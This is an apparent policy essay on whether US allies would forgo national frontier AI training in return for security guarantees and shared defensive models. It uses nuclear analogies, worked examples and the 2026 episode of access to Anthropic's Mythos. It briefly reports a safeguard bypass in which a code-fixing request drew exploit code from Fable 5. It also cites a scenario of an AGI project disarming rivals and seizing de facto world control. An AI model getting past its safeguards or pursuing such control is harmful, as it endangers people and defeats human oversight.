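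However, allies would need the right kind of access to the guarantor's model. If the guarantor keeps the model weights on its own servers, the ally has to adapt the model there, and the guarantor can interrupt that work. If the ally holds a copy, it can keep using that version after a quarrel, but the copy will become outdated. Buyers of advanced weapons already face a similar problem. France sold India Rafale fighters but withheld the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to integrate its own weapons, Gupta writes.

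The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia thinks allies should not accept this kind of dependence. ICDS (2026) argues that European NATO members must be able to use AI in defense without the United States, "especially in the form of advanced models", because they need such models to coordinate operations across all domains of warfare. This is mainly an argument for independent use, which copies of American models on European servers could provide for a while. But those copies would not give Europe the next generation of models, and the brief also calls for an entire European AI ecosystem.

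### Five differences from the bomb

Hatz collects objections to the nuclear analogy. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that its progress is fast and uncertain. She replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Five differences bear most directly on whether a state could agree to abstain.

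| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Enough material for one weapon, or a test | Gradual improvement, with computing power as a rough marker |
| Use | In reserve, and never in war since 1945 | Every day |
| Civilian income | None from the weapon itself | Potentially large |
| Visibility | Special materials and facilities, though some states have hidden them for years | Conspicuous sites for the largest training runs, but little sign of their purpose |
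| Catching up after abstaining | Several years | Perhaps a year or two with enough chips, much longer without them |

A nuclear program has a recognizable endpoint, but frontier AI development does not. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a state needs for a first weapon, and a test confirms that it has one. For AI, Belfield reports that by 2024 a training run of 10^26 calculations had become a common trigger for government scrutiny. Regulators intend to raise that figure over time, and it is only a proxy for a model's abilities, because developers often discover those after training.

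Military AI has no clear threshold, which makes it harder for a guarantor to coerce an ally into giving it up. A president could credibly threaten to abandon an ally that tested a bomb, but the same threat would be hard to believe against an ally whose latest model used 20 percent more computing power than the rules allowed. The ally could exceed the limit in small steps, none of them worth a crisis. The nuclear threshold was also blurred, as Japan's centrifuges showed, but the final steps to a bomb were large.

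A movable limit also benefits the ally. If the limit rises with the frontier, the ally can still train models that were among the best a few years earlier. Staying behind the leaders is a smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons entirely.

An ally without nuclear weapons does not need them day to day, and in a crisis its guarantor operates them. Armies use AI every day, however, and they cannot borrow a system only in a crisis, because their officers must already know how it behaves and where it fails. A guarantee that replaced an ally's own frontier training would therefore have to include permanent access to models. But many daily tasks, such as sorting images or planning repairs, do not require the newest model or one the ally trained itself. The newest models matter most where two sides compete directly, as when one side attacks a network that the other defends.

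The risk of abstaining depends on how long it takes to catch up. Britain took almost six years to get from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. The leaders in AI are closer together. Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He also accused Chinese developers of distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one, and said it let them copy American models "for a fraction of the price".

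An abstaining ally would take longer than that. China has kept up by working on frontier models continuously and with vast resources. Gupta cites an estimate that China and the United States together hold 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of the top machine learning researchers. A state that stopped frontier training would lose specialists and experience, and it could not store the hardware for later. Plutonium remains usable for decades, but Belfield points out that new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. A simple bomb of 1945 design would still frighten any enemy, while a model that matched last year's frontier might lose to this year's.

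Fast catch-up would make abstaining safer for the ally, because it would be exposed for less time if the guarantor let it down. But the other members of a joint project would get less warning before the ally returned to the race, so its promise would be worth less to them. Sharing the project's models more freely has a similar trade-off, because the ally loses less by abstaining but can more easily copy the models through distillation.

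### When the program earns money

The earlier worked example set the national program's net cost, K, at 30, which suits a nuclear weapons program. A frontier AI model can earn money from banks, hospitals and software companies, and the armed forces can use it every day. Both uses reduce K and could push it below zero.

Suppose that K is −10, so that the program would be worth having even in a world without enemies. A guarantee that continues whether or not the government keeps the program cannot stop it. A threat to withdraw protection barely helps, because the program is still worth having as long as 100 × (0.8 − 0.9c) is greater than −10, which is true for every credibility (c) below 1. If the government were certain that the guarantor would defend it, keeping the program and giving it up would be equally good.

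Two changes would make the guarantee matter again. One is to pay states that abstain. Suppose the joint project offered such a state a share of its income worth 20, much like the equity in Forethought's proposal. The state would lose that share by building, which would raise K from −10 to 10.

The other concerns the program's military value. In the example, the program prevents 80 percent of the loss from an attack, which may be reasonable for a bomb but is probably too high for frontier training alone. A state that still adapted and fielded models itself would lose only the difference between its own frontier models and borrowed ones. The program might also not survive a war. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure, according to Gupta. The table shows the result if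 frontier training would prevent only 20 percent of the loss.

| Case | Credibility needed if protection continues regardless | Credibility needed if protection ends when the state builds |
|---|---|---|
| Program earns 10 | No level is enough | 1.00 |
| Project also pays 20 for abstaining | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Program earns 10 but prevents only 20 percent of the loss | No level is enough | 0.33 |
| Both changes together | 0.56 | 0.11 |

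The numbers are invented, as before, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size. A promise of protection cannot by itself stop a program that makes money, however little the program adds to the state's defense. The guarantor has to add a threat or a payment. A threat to abandon an ally over a profitable technology company would be hard to believe, so payment looks more promising. In the last case, payment would be enough when combined with a guarantee that the ally thinks is only slightly more likely than not to hold.

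One reply is that frontier training costs too much for most states to profit from it. In 2024, Belfield expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later. He thought that by 2030 the largest run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions. Recent spending plans are on a similar scale. Michael told the Senate that American developers would have spent hundreds of billions within the next couple of years. South Korea's sovereign AI plan is worth $75 billion, and the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure alone is about seven times what Britain plans to spend on autonomous systems by 2030.

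If K is that large, most allies do not need persuading. In the example, with the program again preventing 80 percent of the loss, the state would stay out of frontier training at any K above 80, with or without protection. A guarantee without a threat could change the decision only if K were between 8 and 80. Such a guarantee would matter for states that could afford a frontier program and want one for their security, but could not expect to profit from it. South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany may be in this group.

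The cost argument has two weaknesses. First, it treats the total cost as the government's cost, although private investors pay for much of the work in countries with strong AI companies. K could therefore be low or negative for the government of a country with a successful developer and very high for its neighbor. Second, states can share the cost, as the *Blueprint* for middle-sized economies proposes. If a program would cost one state 100, five partners sharing it equally would each pay 20, and a program that none of them could justify alone would become worthwhile for all of them. The guarantor would then have to satisfy the whole group.

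Spending more does not necessarily bring independence. Gupta gives the example of India, whose national AI mission has deployed more than 38,000 processors, all of them foreign, and which runs 90 percent of its AI computing on American servers. A government in that position would pay for a national program and still depend on the state it wanted independence from.

### Could anyone check that an ally was abstaining?

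Guarantors and fellow members would want proof that an ally had stopped frontier training. Belfield thinks the chip industry makes such proof feasible. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, restricts goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in producing advanced AI chips are handled by only one to three companies, all based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. He concludes that the chip supply chain is "arguably" more concentrated than the nuclear one, and therefore easier to monitor.

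This would help most with counting chips. Belfield suggests that a registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A frontier training run needs so many chips that random audits would probably reveal a large diversion. The buildings and power supply would also be hard to hide. A frontier program would therefore be harder to keep secret than South Korea's early nuclear work, which needed only a small group of scientists and a few foreign purchases.

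Concentration is much less help in finding out what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched uranium by sampling it, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of the calculations it has run. An ally that gave up frontier training would still want large data centers to run AI for its companies and public services, and it could use some of the same machines for a forbidden training run.

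Inspectors would therefore need information about how chips are used. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, without revealing the content of the work. The scheme is still a proposal. He wanted to build on US reporting requirements for large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, but these came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Nuclear inspection also developed slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded.

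These checks would not work for adaptation or fielding. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, and a drone can fly with an ordinary chip. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program set out to buy some 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or about $2,900 each, and no inspectorate could track the processors inside them. Frontier training, the part of a program that outsiders can check, is also the part an ally is most likely to give up, which is some encouragement for a deal limited to it.

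Even there, the advantage may not last. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduced the need for huge data centers. Chip controls also encourage more efficient methods, new domestic suppliers and smuggling, though he judged smuggling to be relatively small in 2024. A state could also use distillation to get close to the frontier with fewer chips than a registry would be designed to detect.

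The concentration of suppliers would also give some allies bargaining power that they lacked in the nuclear case. The United States needs machines, materials and components from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to make advanced chips, and all three countries are on Forethought's list of founding members. South Korea had nothing comparable to withhold in the 1970s.

Stronger checks would give the guarantor more control. Belfield discusses a proposed chip that works only while an outside authority keeps renewing a signed permission. Such a chip could enforce a ban on frontier training without inspectors, but whoever signed the permissions could also shut down an ally's data centers. Nuclear inspectors can report a violation but cannot switch off a reactor from abroad. Some British policymakers already worry about an American "kill switch" in the military AI they are buying.

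## Sharing defensive AI with allies

A guarantor that shares a defensive system provides that help before a crisis, whereas it has to keep a promise to fight during one, when fighting is most dangerous for it. Germany and Japan own American-designed Patriot air defense batteries, and their crews could fire at an incoming missile without an American president first deciding to risk war. Both countries still need American parts and software.

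Shared AI could also help defend against cyberattacks, which alliance promises cover poorly. In 2007, cyberattacks disrupted banks, newspapers and government websites in Estonia, a NATO member, during a quarrel with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. Nobody could prove who had ordered the attacks, and the allies sent experts rather than invoking Article 5. AI that found and repaired weak points in Estonian software would have helped Estonia regardless of what its allies decided.

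### Hosted access, copies and joint systems

Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model on servers it controls and the ally's staff use it over a network. The American company Anthropic shares its strongest cyber models this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, partners reach the model through the company's own service or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The developer can end access at any time, a cloud company can end it for its own customers, and a government with authority over either company can order it to do so.

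Hosted access protects the model fairly well because users never hold the weights, although they could still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The ally's own secrets are more exposed, because it has to send its code to someone else's servers, and the results show where its systems are weak. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps data from customers' use of that model for 30 days to detect and study misuse. An ally's government might not want code from its military networks stored there even briefly.

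If the ally instead receives a copy of the weights, it can run the model on its own machines without sending its code abroad, and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. The guarantor can then stop the model only if it has built some control into the hardware. But the ally, or anyone who steals its copy, can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that limiting a powerful model to a few users also makes its weights more attractive to steal.

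Each additional copy of a model creates another place to steal it from, and the guarantor cannot take a leaked model back. Suppose ten allies hold copies and each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its copy to a spy. The chance that at least one copy leaks is then about 18 percent in the first year and 45 percent over three years.

The allies could also own and run one system together. NATO has operated a shared fleet of radar aircraft with mixed crews since the 1980s. Any member can weaken such a system by withdrawing its people, as Germany did in 2011 when it pulled its crews from flights over the Mediterranean to stay out of the war in Libya. The state that hosts the servers of a joint AI system could shut it down, unless the members divided control so that none of them could run or stop it alone. Staff from every member would also see the other members' weaknesses, and one disloyal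 employee could reveal them all.

The earlier worked example shows how much the form of sharing matters. In its original numbers, the program costs 30 and protection continues whether or not the state builds. The table adds the assumptions that cyberattacks account for 40 of the expected loss of 100 and that a shared defensive system prevents 90 percent of that part while it works. It gives the credibility above which the state no longer needs its own program.

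| Shared defensive system | If the guarantor's promise also covers cyberattacks | If the promise covers only other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | No level is enough |
| Hosted access that ends if the guarantor abandons the ally | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| A copy that keeps working | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| An aging copy that prevents half as much | 0.60 | 0.82 |

If the security guarantee covers cyberattacks, hosted access adds almost nothing, because the ally would lose it just when the guarantor abandoned it. A copy of the system helps much more, because the ally could keep using it whatever the guarantor later decided. If the guarantee does not cover cyberattacks, as the Estonian case suggests it may not, even hosted access helps a lot, and it helps more than an outdated copy. These results rest on invented numbers, which assume that the guarantor ends hosted access only if it abandons the ally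 altogether.

### NATO's nuclear sharing

The United States has shared weapons with allies for decades without giving up control of them. By most estimates it keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime. In a war, allied pilots could drop them only after the American president authorized it.

Washington once controlled these weapons less tightly. When members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960, they found allied pilots on alert in aircraft already loaded with American bombs, with little more than an armed American sentry to stop them taking off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks for the weapons, and only the United States held the codes, so an ally could seize a locked bomb but could not readily use it. Washington could also take the weapons away. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey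 were close to war over Cyprus, it removed its bombs from alert aircraft in both countries.

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the ally also has a veto, since it can refuse to provide the pilots, aircraft and runways. Hosted AI gives the ally no such veto, because the developer can run the model without the ally's help. It also does not give the ally a seat in a body like the Nuclear Planning Group.

Locks on nuclear weapons also place little burden on the ally, because a locked bomb still deters an attack. The same arrangement would be a greater burden on an ally that needed hosted AI every day.

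An ally with a copy of the weights would be in a position more like Britain's with its submarine missiles. Britain can fire them without American permission, but it draws them from a pool that the United States maintains in Georgia. If Washington ended the arrangement, the missiles at sea would still work, and Britain would have time to look for an alternative. A copied AI model would probably give an ally less time, since it would become outdated sooner than a missile.

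Nuclear sharing gave allies a role in their own defense and made it easier for them to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it did not satisfy Adenauer's government, which already had American warheads on its soil when it began a nuclear project with France and Italy.

### Why the defensive half is hard to share alone

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some let an intruder take control of a machine or steal data. Defenders try to find these flaws first, judge how serious they are, write fixes and persuade everyone who runs the software to install them. AI models can now do much of the searching. They can also draft fixes, test networks with simulated attacks, watch for intruders and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common errors.

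Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added that the slow part is now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting repairs installed. An ally that received the model would therefore also need enough engineers to do this work.

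Someone who finds a software flaw can either fix it or exploit it. Anthropic attributes the model's strength in security to its general ability to understand and change complex software, so a developer cannot simply remove its ability to attack software and keep its ability to repair it. A guarantor that shares a strong defensive model therefore also shares some means of attack. It has to trust the ally to protect the model from theft and not to use it against others, including the guarantor.

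Developers try to separate the two uses by screening requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. This stops more attackers, but it also stops defenders, whose requests to look for weak points are hard to tell from an attacker's. Anthropic relaxes the screening for professional defenders after checking who they are, so somebody has to decide whom to trust.

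A guarantor could instead keep the model and share only the repairs. This comes closest to sharing pure defense, but the ally would have to hand over its code, and the guarantor would know about each flaw before the ally did. Intelligence agencies have sometimes kept such flaws secret. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers published its tool in 2017. Others then used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

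### A coalition proposal from 2024

In December 2024, the Hoover Institution published *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to organize shared defense. It proposed that the United States and its partners form a coalition to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. Its co-authors included Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The paper set aside how armed forces should use AI, and it did not suggest that allies give up their own programs in return for a place in the coalition.

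The partnership that Zelikow and colleagues propose would mainly study what hostile states or criminals could do with advanced AI, including models unlike any that Western companies make, and develop countermeasures. They compare the dangerous work both tasks require to vaccine research, in which scientists often have to handle the disease, and they accept that the partnership would probably have to build models designed and trained to do terrible harm. It would therefore need a considerable ability to attack to defend its members.

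Membership would be tiered. The core would grow out of the existing cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would not be admitted automatically. Deciding whether to include other allies would be among the hardest choices of 2025. A wider group of countries that supply chips and other essentials could include China.

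Zelikow and colleagues connect the question of membership to the nuclear debates of 1942 to 1963. The Americans and British worked closely at first, fell out and later reconciled. Eisenhower then moved toward sharing more with France and West Germany, but Kennedy pulled back. In their account, these decisions and the choices of West Germany and Japan led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also mention a more direct bargain, modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, in which leading AI states would share the benefits of safe systems with states that accepted limits on their own AI work. They think this is worth considering but take no position on it.

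No government appears to have created the partnership. In 2025 the two institutes at its core dropped "safety" from their names, with the British one becoming the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models and examined Anthropic's safeguards in 2026, but the companies decide much of what the institutes see. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the rules on access as fragmented and set case by case by the AI companies. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is joining Anthropic as its first chief global affairs officer.

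The essay also warned that American security rules would obstruct a multinational enterprise and that companies depend on staff from many countries who need to believe their work makes more than one country safer. Both problems appeared in June 2026.

### Who could use Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to eleven named partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

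Few allied governments had access to the model at first. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in April and found that it was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In a Politico survey of officials from eight European cybersecurity agencies, cited in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model directly.

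Access also depended on the White House, which opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organizations, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. TeckNexus describes the British institute as the only foreign body with access at that point, while Stanciuc's account of the period refers to a few countries. American agencies had less difficulty, and the NSA was using the model while the White House opposed wider civilian access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026).

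The European Commission asked Anthropic for access to Mythos for weeks without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, with the Commission's AI Office and with European businesses and governments, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Having a second supplier gave the EU some protection against Anthropic's refusal.

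By June Anthropic was widening access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing. On June 2 Anthropic said it was admitting about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of the countries, attributed to a person familiar with the matter. The list includes France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, as well as India and Switzerland, which have no defense treaty with the United States.

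### The June export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the letter.

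As Anthropic described it, the order covered "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees, so it applied to British and Japanese users just as it did to Russian ones. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote that, as far as it had been told, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A defender would make the same request. In one case the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could produce the same demonstration. These claims come from a company that wanted its product back on sale, and the government did not explain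 its concern in detail in its letter. Even so, the dispute shows how hard it is to agree on which uses of a model are defensive.

Washington restored access to American organizations first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 without an export license. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major American companies and government agencies, and says the permission included their foreign employees. A German engineer at a listed American company could therefore use the model again, while Anthropic's partners in Germany could not.

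On June 30 the government lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organizations and was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

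Australia's security agencies, which had received a preview of Mythos only two weeks before the order, were among those that had not regained access when the controls ended, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Anthropic had said the order did not affect its other models, so it is unclear why the agencies would have lost the preview version. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

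Export law usually covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border. The weights of Anthropic's model stayed in the United States while foreigners used the model from abroad, and Reddie argues that American law has not settled whether such use counts as an export. An ally that relies on hosted access therefore has little legal certainty, even when its contract with the company is sound.

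### From the Ankara summit to December

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after Fable 5 returned. Before the meeting, Stanciuc expected the official program to barely mention access to AI, although Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, was urging the alliance to adapt quickly to the new models. The summit does not appear to have produced an agreement on access. A week later, the Estonian institute ICDS (2026) found European allies more confident in dealing with President Trump and attributed this partly to their own defense spending.

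Britain, the first ally to test Mythos, then lost its early access. After the June controls, Anthropic had promised designated American government partners expanded early access to its new models. On September 1 it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, though comparable American organizations did get early access, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic did not explain its decision, and The Next Web could not independently confirm the report.

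Withholding one model from Britain's AI safety testing institute may not amount to a policy. A British government spokesperson told ITPro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a week earlier. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, expected more exclusions and called any British strategy that relied on the testing institute's access beyond the next two years "unserious".

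ENISA began testing Mythos 5 that same month, more than three months after Bloomberg reported that it would get access to the Mythos model. It did not have Mythos 5.1, so European defenders were still a version behind approved American users and would have been a version behind any attacker that obtained the newer model.

On September 22 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems. It is meant to help the two countries' forces work together, use AI for defense and protect critical infrastructure, according to War on the Rocks. No other agreement in 2026 comes closer to an alliance agreement on shared defensive AI. To be comparable to a guarantee, it would need a commitment to keep supplying models in a crisis or to consult Britain before cutting them off, and there is no public sign that it contains one.

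Anthropic appears to have last changed its terms on October 6, when it expanded its program for verified security professionals. It now offers three tiers of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and is moving existing members of Project Glasswing into one of them. A company program like this can admit many more defenders than a treaty could, but the company can also change it.

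### Did the interruption make allies want their own programs?

If the interruption raised demand, governments without plans for frontier training should have started making them after June, or existing plans should have grown. By December, no government appears to have announced a new frontier program and cited the June order as its reason. But budgets take a year or more to change, so it is still early to judge.

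Much of the interest in independent AI predates the June interruption. France and the EU announced large investment plans for AI in February 2025, and South Korea chose teams to build national models that August. The German defense company Helsing, whose software already runs in fighter jets and in drones used in Ukraine, also formed a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral in 2025. They plan to build AI models into defense equipment to improve soldiers' awareness and decisions. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* presents the partnership as part of Europe's response to its dependence on American AI. That may be the motive, but the June interruption cannot have caused an agreement made the year before.

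The interruption gave advocates of national programs a better argument. Niusha Shafiabady, an Australian researcher, told Information Age that access to overseas models is not the same as sovereignty. British worries about a "kill switch" include losing models the armed forces already use, according to War on the Rocks. The magazine adds that even without a hostile decision, Britain has little leverage over American companies and depends on their goodwill to examine the models at all.

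Yet governments mostly responded by asking for more access. Britain signed its new partnership with Washington three weeks after its institute missed out on access to Mythos 5.1, and ENISA kept negotiating until it got access. One possible explanation is that frontier training costs too much for most allies, so they may have no better choice even if they trust the supplier less. Another is that they thought the June order was a mistake Washington was unlikely to repeat.

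The order was probably a less severe test than it looked. It did not last long, no ally is known to have been under attack, and Americans lost access to the models too. Allies could also use OpenAI's models instead. But a second American supplier protects an ally only against one company's decision, and in June Washington asked both companies to restrict their newest models. A European government that wanted protection against such requests would need a European model or a copy of an American one.

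The episode also suggests that hosted access can be less reliable than the alliance itself. Every American defense treaty remained in force when the models went offline. The earlier calculation overstated the reliability of hosted access because it assumed that access would end only if the guarantor abandoned its ally. An ally could trust the United States to defend it against invasion and still reasonably doubt that it would have access to the same AI tools next month.

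Better terms might restore some of that trust. Washington could promise notice before a cut-off, exempt allied governments from emergency controls, or give an ally a sealed copy of a model for use in a crisis. Each would make the June experience less likely to recur, but a sealed copy would also bring back the risk of theft.

Even with reliable access, Europeans may object to how American military AI is designed and used. In its November brief, ICDS notes that NATO's members once agreed on principles for using military AI responsibly, and that Europeans assumed the weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. ICDS argues that the second Trump administration has since put speed ahead of many of the concerns behind those principles, while Europeans still give priority to safety, transparency and accountability. A government that objects to how an American system selects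 its targets may want a European one even if it never loses access to the American one.

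## Trusting a guarantor that holds the most capable AI

An ally that leaves frontier AI to its guarantor has to ask whether the guarantor would fight for it, and also how the guarantor would behave once AI had made the guarantor far stronger than everyone else, if that happened. The guarantor might lose interest in an ally it no longer needed, or start to coerce it.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In the standard account, published in 1995, James Fearon explained that a state expecting to become much stronger cannot easily convince a weaker one that it will keep today's bargain once it is stronger, because no court or police force can make it do so. The weaker state may then reject a deal that would have benefited both.

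For now, the United States has practical reasons to treat its allies well. It needs Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips to build AI, and it needs bases overseas. AI could weaken those reasons by helping the country make its own chips or fight with fewer bases. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI quickly uses it to develop far more capable systems. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very fast and disarm rival powers without bloodshed, which would make it a world government in practice. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but thinks nobody can rule it out.

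Guarantors have also alarmed or wronged their allies without using AI. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency had monitored German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, apparently since 2002. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out military or economic force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member.

The worked example can include this danger. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the guarantor will coerce the ally, that this would cause a loss of 400, and that a national program would prevent half of it. This adds 10 to the program's average value (0.05 × 400 × 0.5), however reliable the guarantor is against outside attackers. The program is worthwhile when 80 × (1 − 0.9c) + 10 exceeds 30, so the credibility needed to make it unnecessary rises from 0.69 to 0.83. If the chance of coercion were above 11 percent, the program would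 be worthwhile at any level of credibility.

This assumes that the ally's program would help against the guarantor. If the guarantor were far ahead, a second-rate program might prevent none of the loss, so the ally would be in danger but have no reason to build one. A government that fears its guarantor therefore has a reason to start a program early, while the gap is small.

### What the Budapest Memorandum secured for Ukraine

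When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, as Belenkina and Zsámboki recount in *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. It agreed to give up the weapons, and on December 5, 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994).

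The three powers promised little beyond restraint. They would respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, and not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power. They had to help only if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", and then only by seeking action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The four states would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

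The English text of the Budapest Memorandum uses the word "assurances", which American negotiators preferred because it did not suggest a duty to defend Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally valid, use a word that normally means "guarantees". Lawyers also disagree about the memorandum's legal status, and the legal scholar Thomas Grant used it to examine how to tell a legal instrument from a political one. In 2013 Belarus, which had received a nearly identical memorandum, complained that American sanctions broke the clause on economic coercion. The US embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding.

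Russian troops seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on March 5, but Russia's minister did not join them. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. President Vladimir Putin had already argued that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, which put its text on the public record but brought no help.

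The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* goes a little too far in concluding that the seizure of Crimea proved the memorandum useless and that the illusion of a guarantee distracted Ukraine from planning its security with the West. Under related agreements, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money for dismantling missiles, and most of this arrived while the warheads were leaving. Only the promises that had to last for decades failed. After 2022, the United States and Britain also sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons, though the memorandum did not require them to.

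It is also unclear how much safety Ukraine gave up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the nuclear weapons usable. But once the last warheads had gone to Russia in June 1996, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Russia was poor and relied on Western loans in 1994, but it was much stronger by 2014, when it broke its promise. Britain and the United States had made promises only about their own conduct, so they had no duty to stop Russia.

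### How "Intelsat for AGI" would share control

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's proposal for an international project, calls it "Intelsat for AGI". The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other members, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The European members had considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology.

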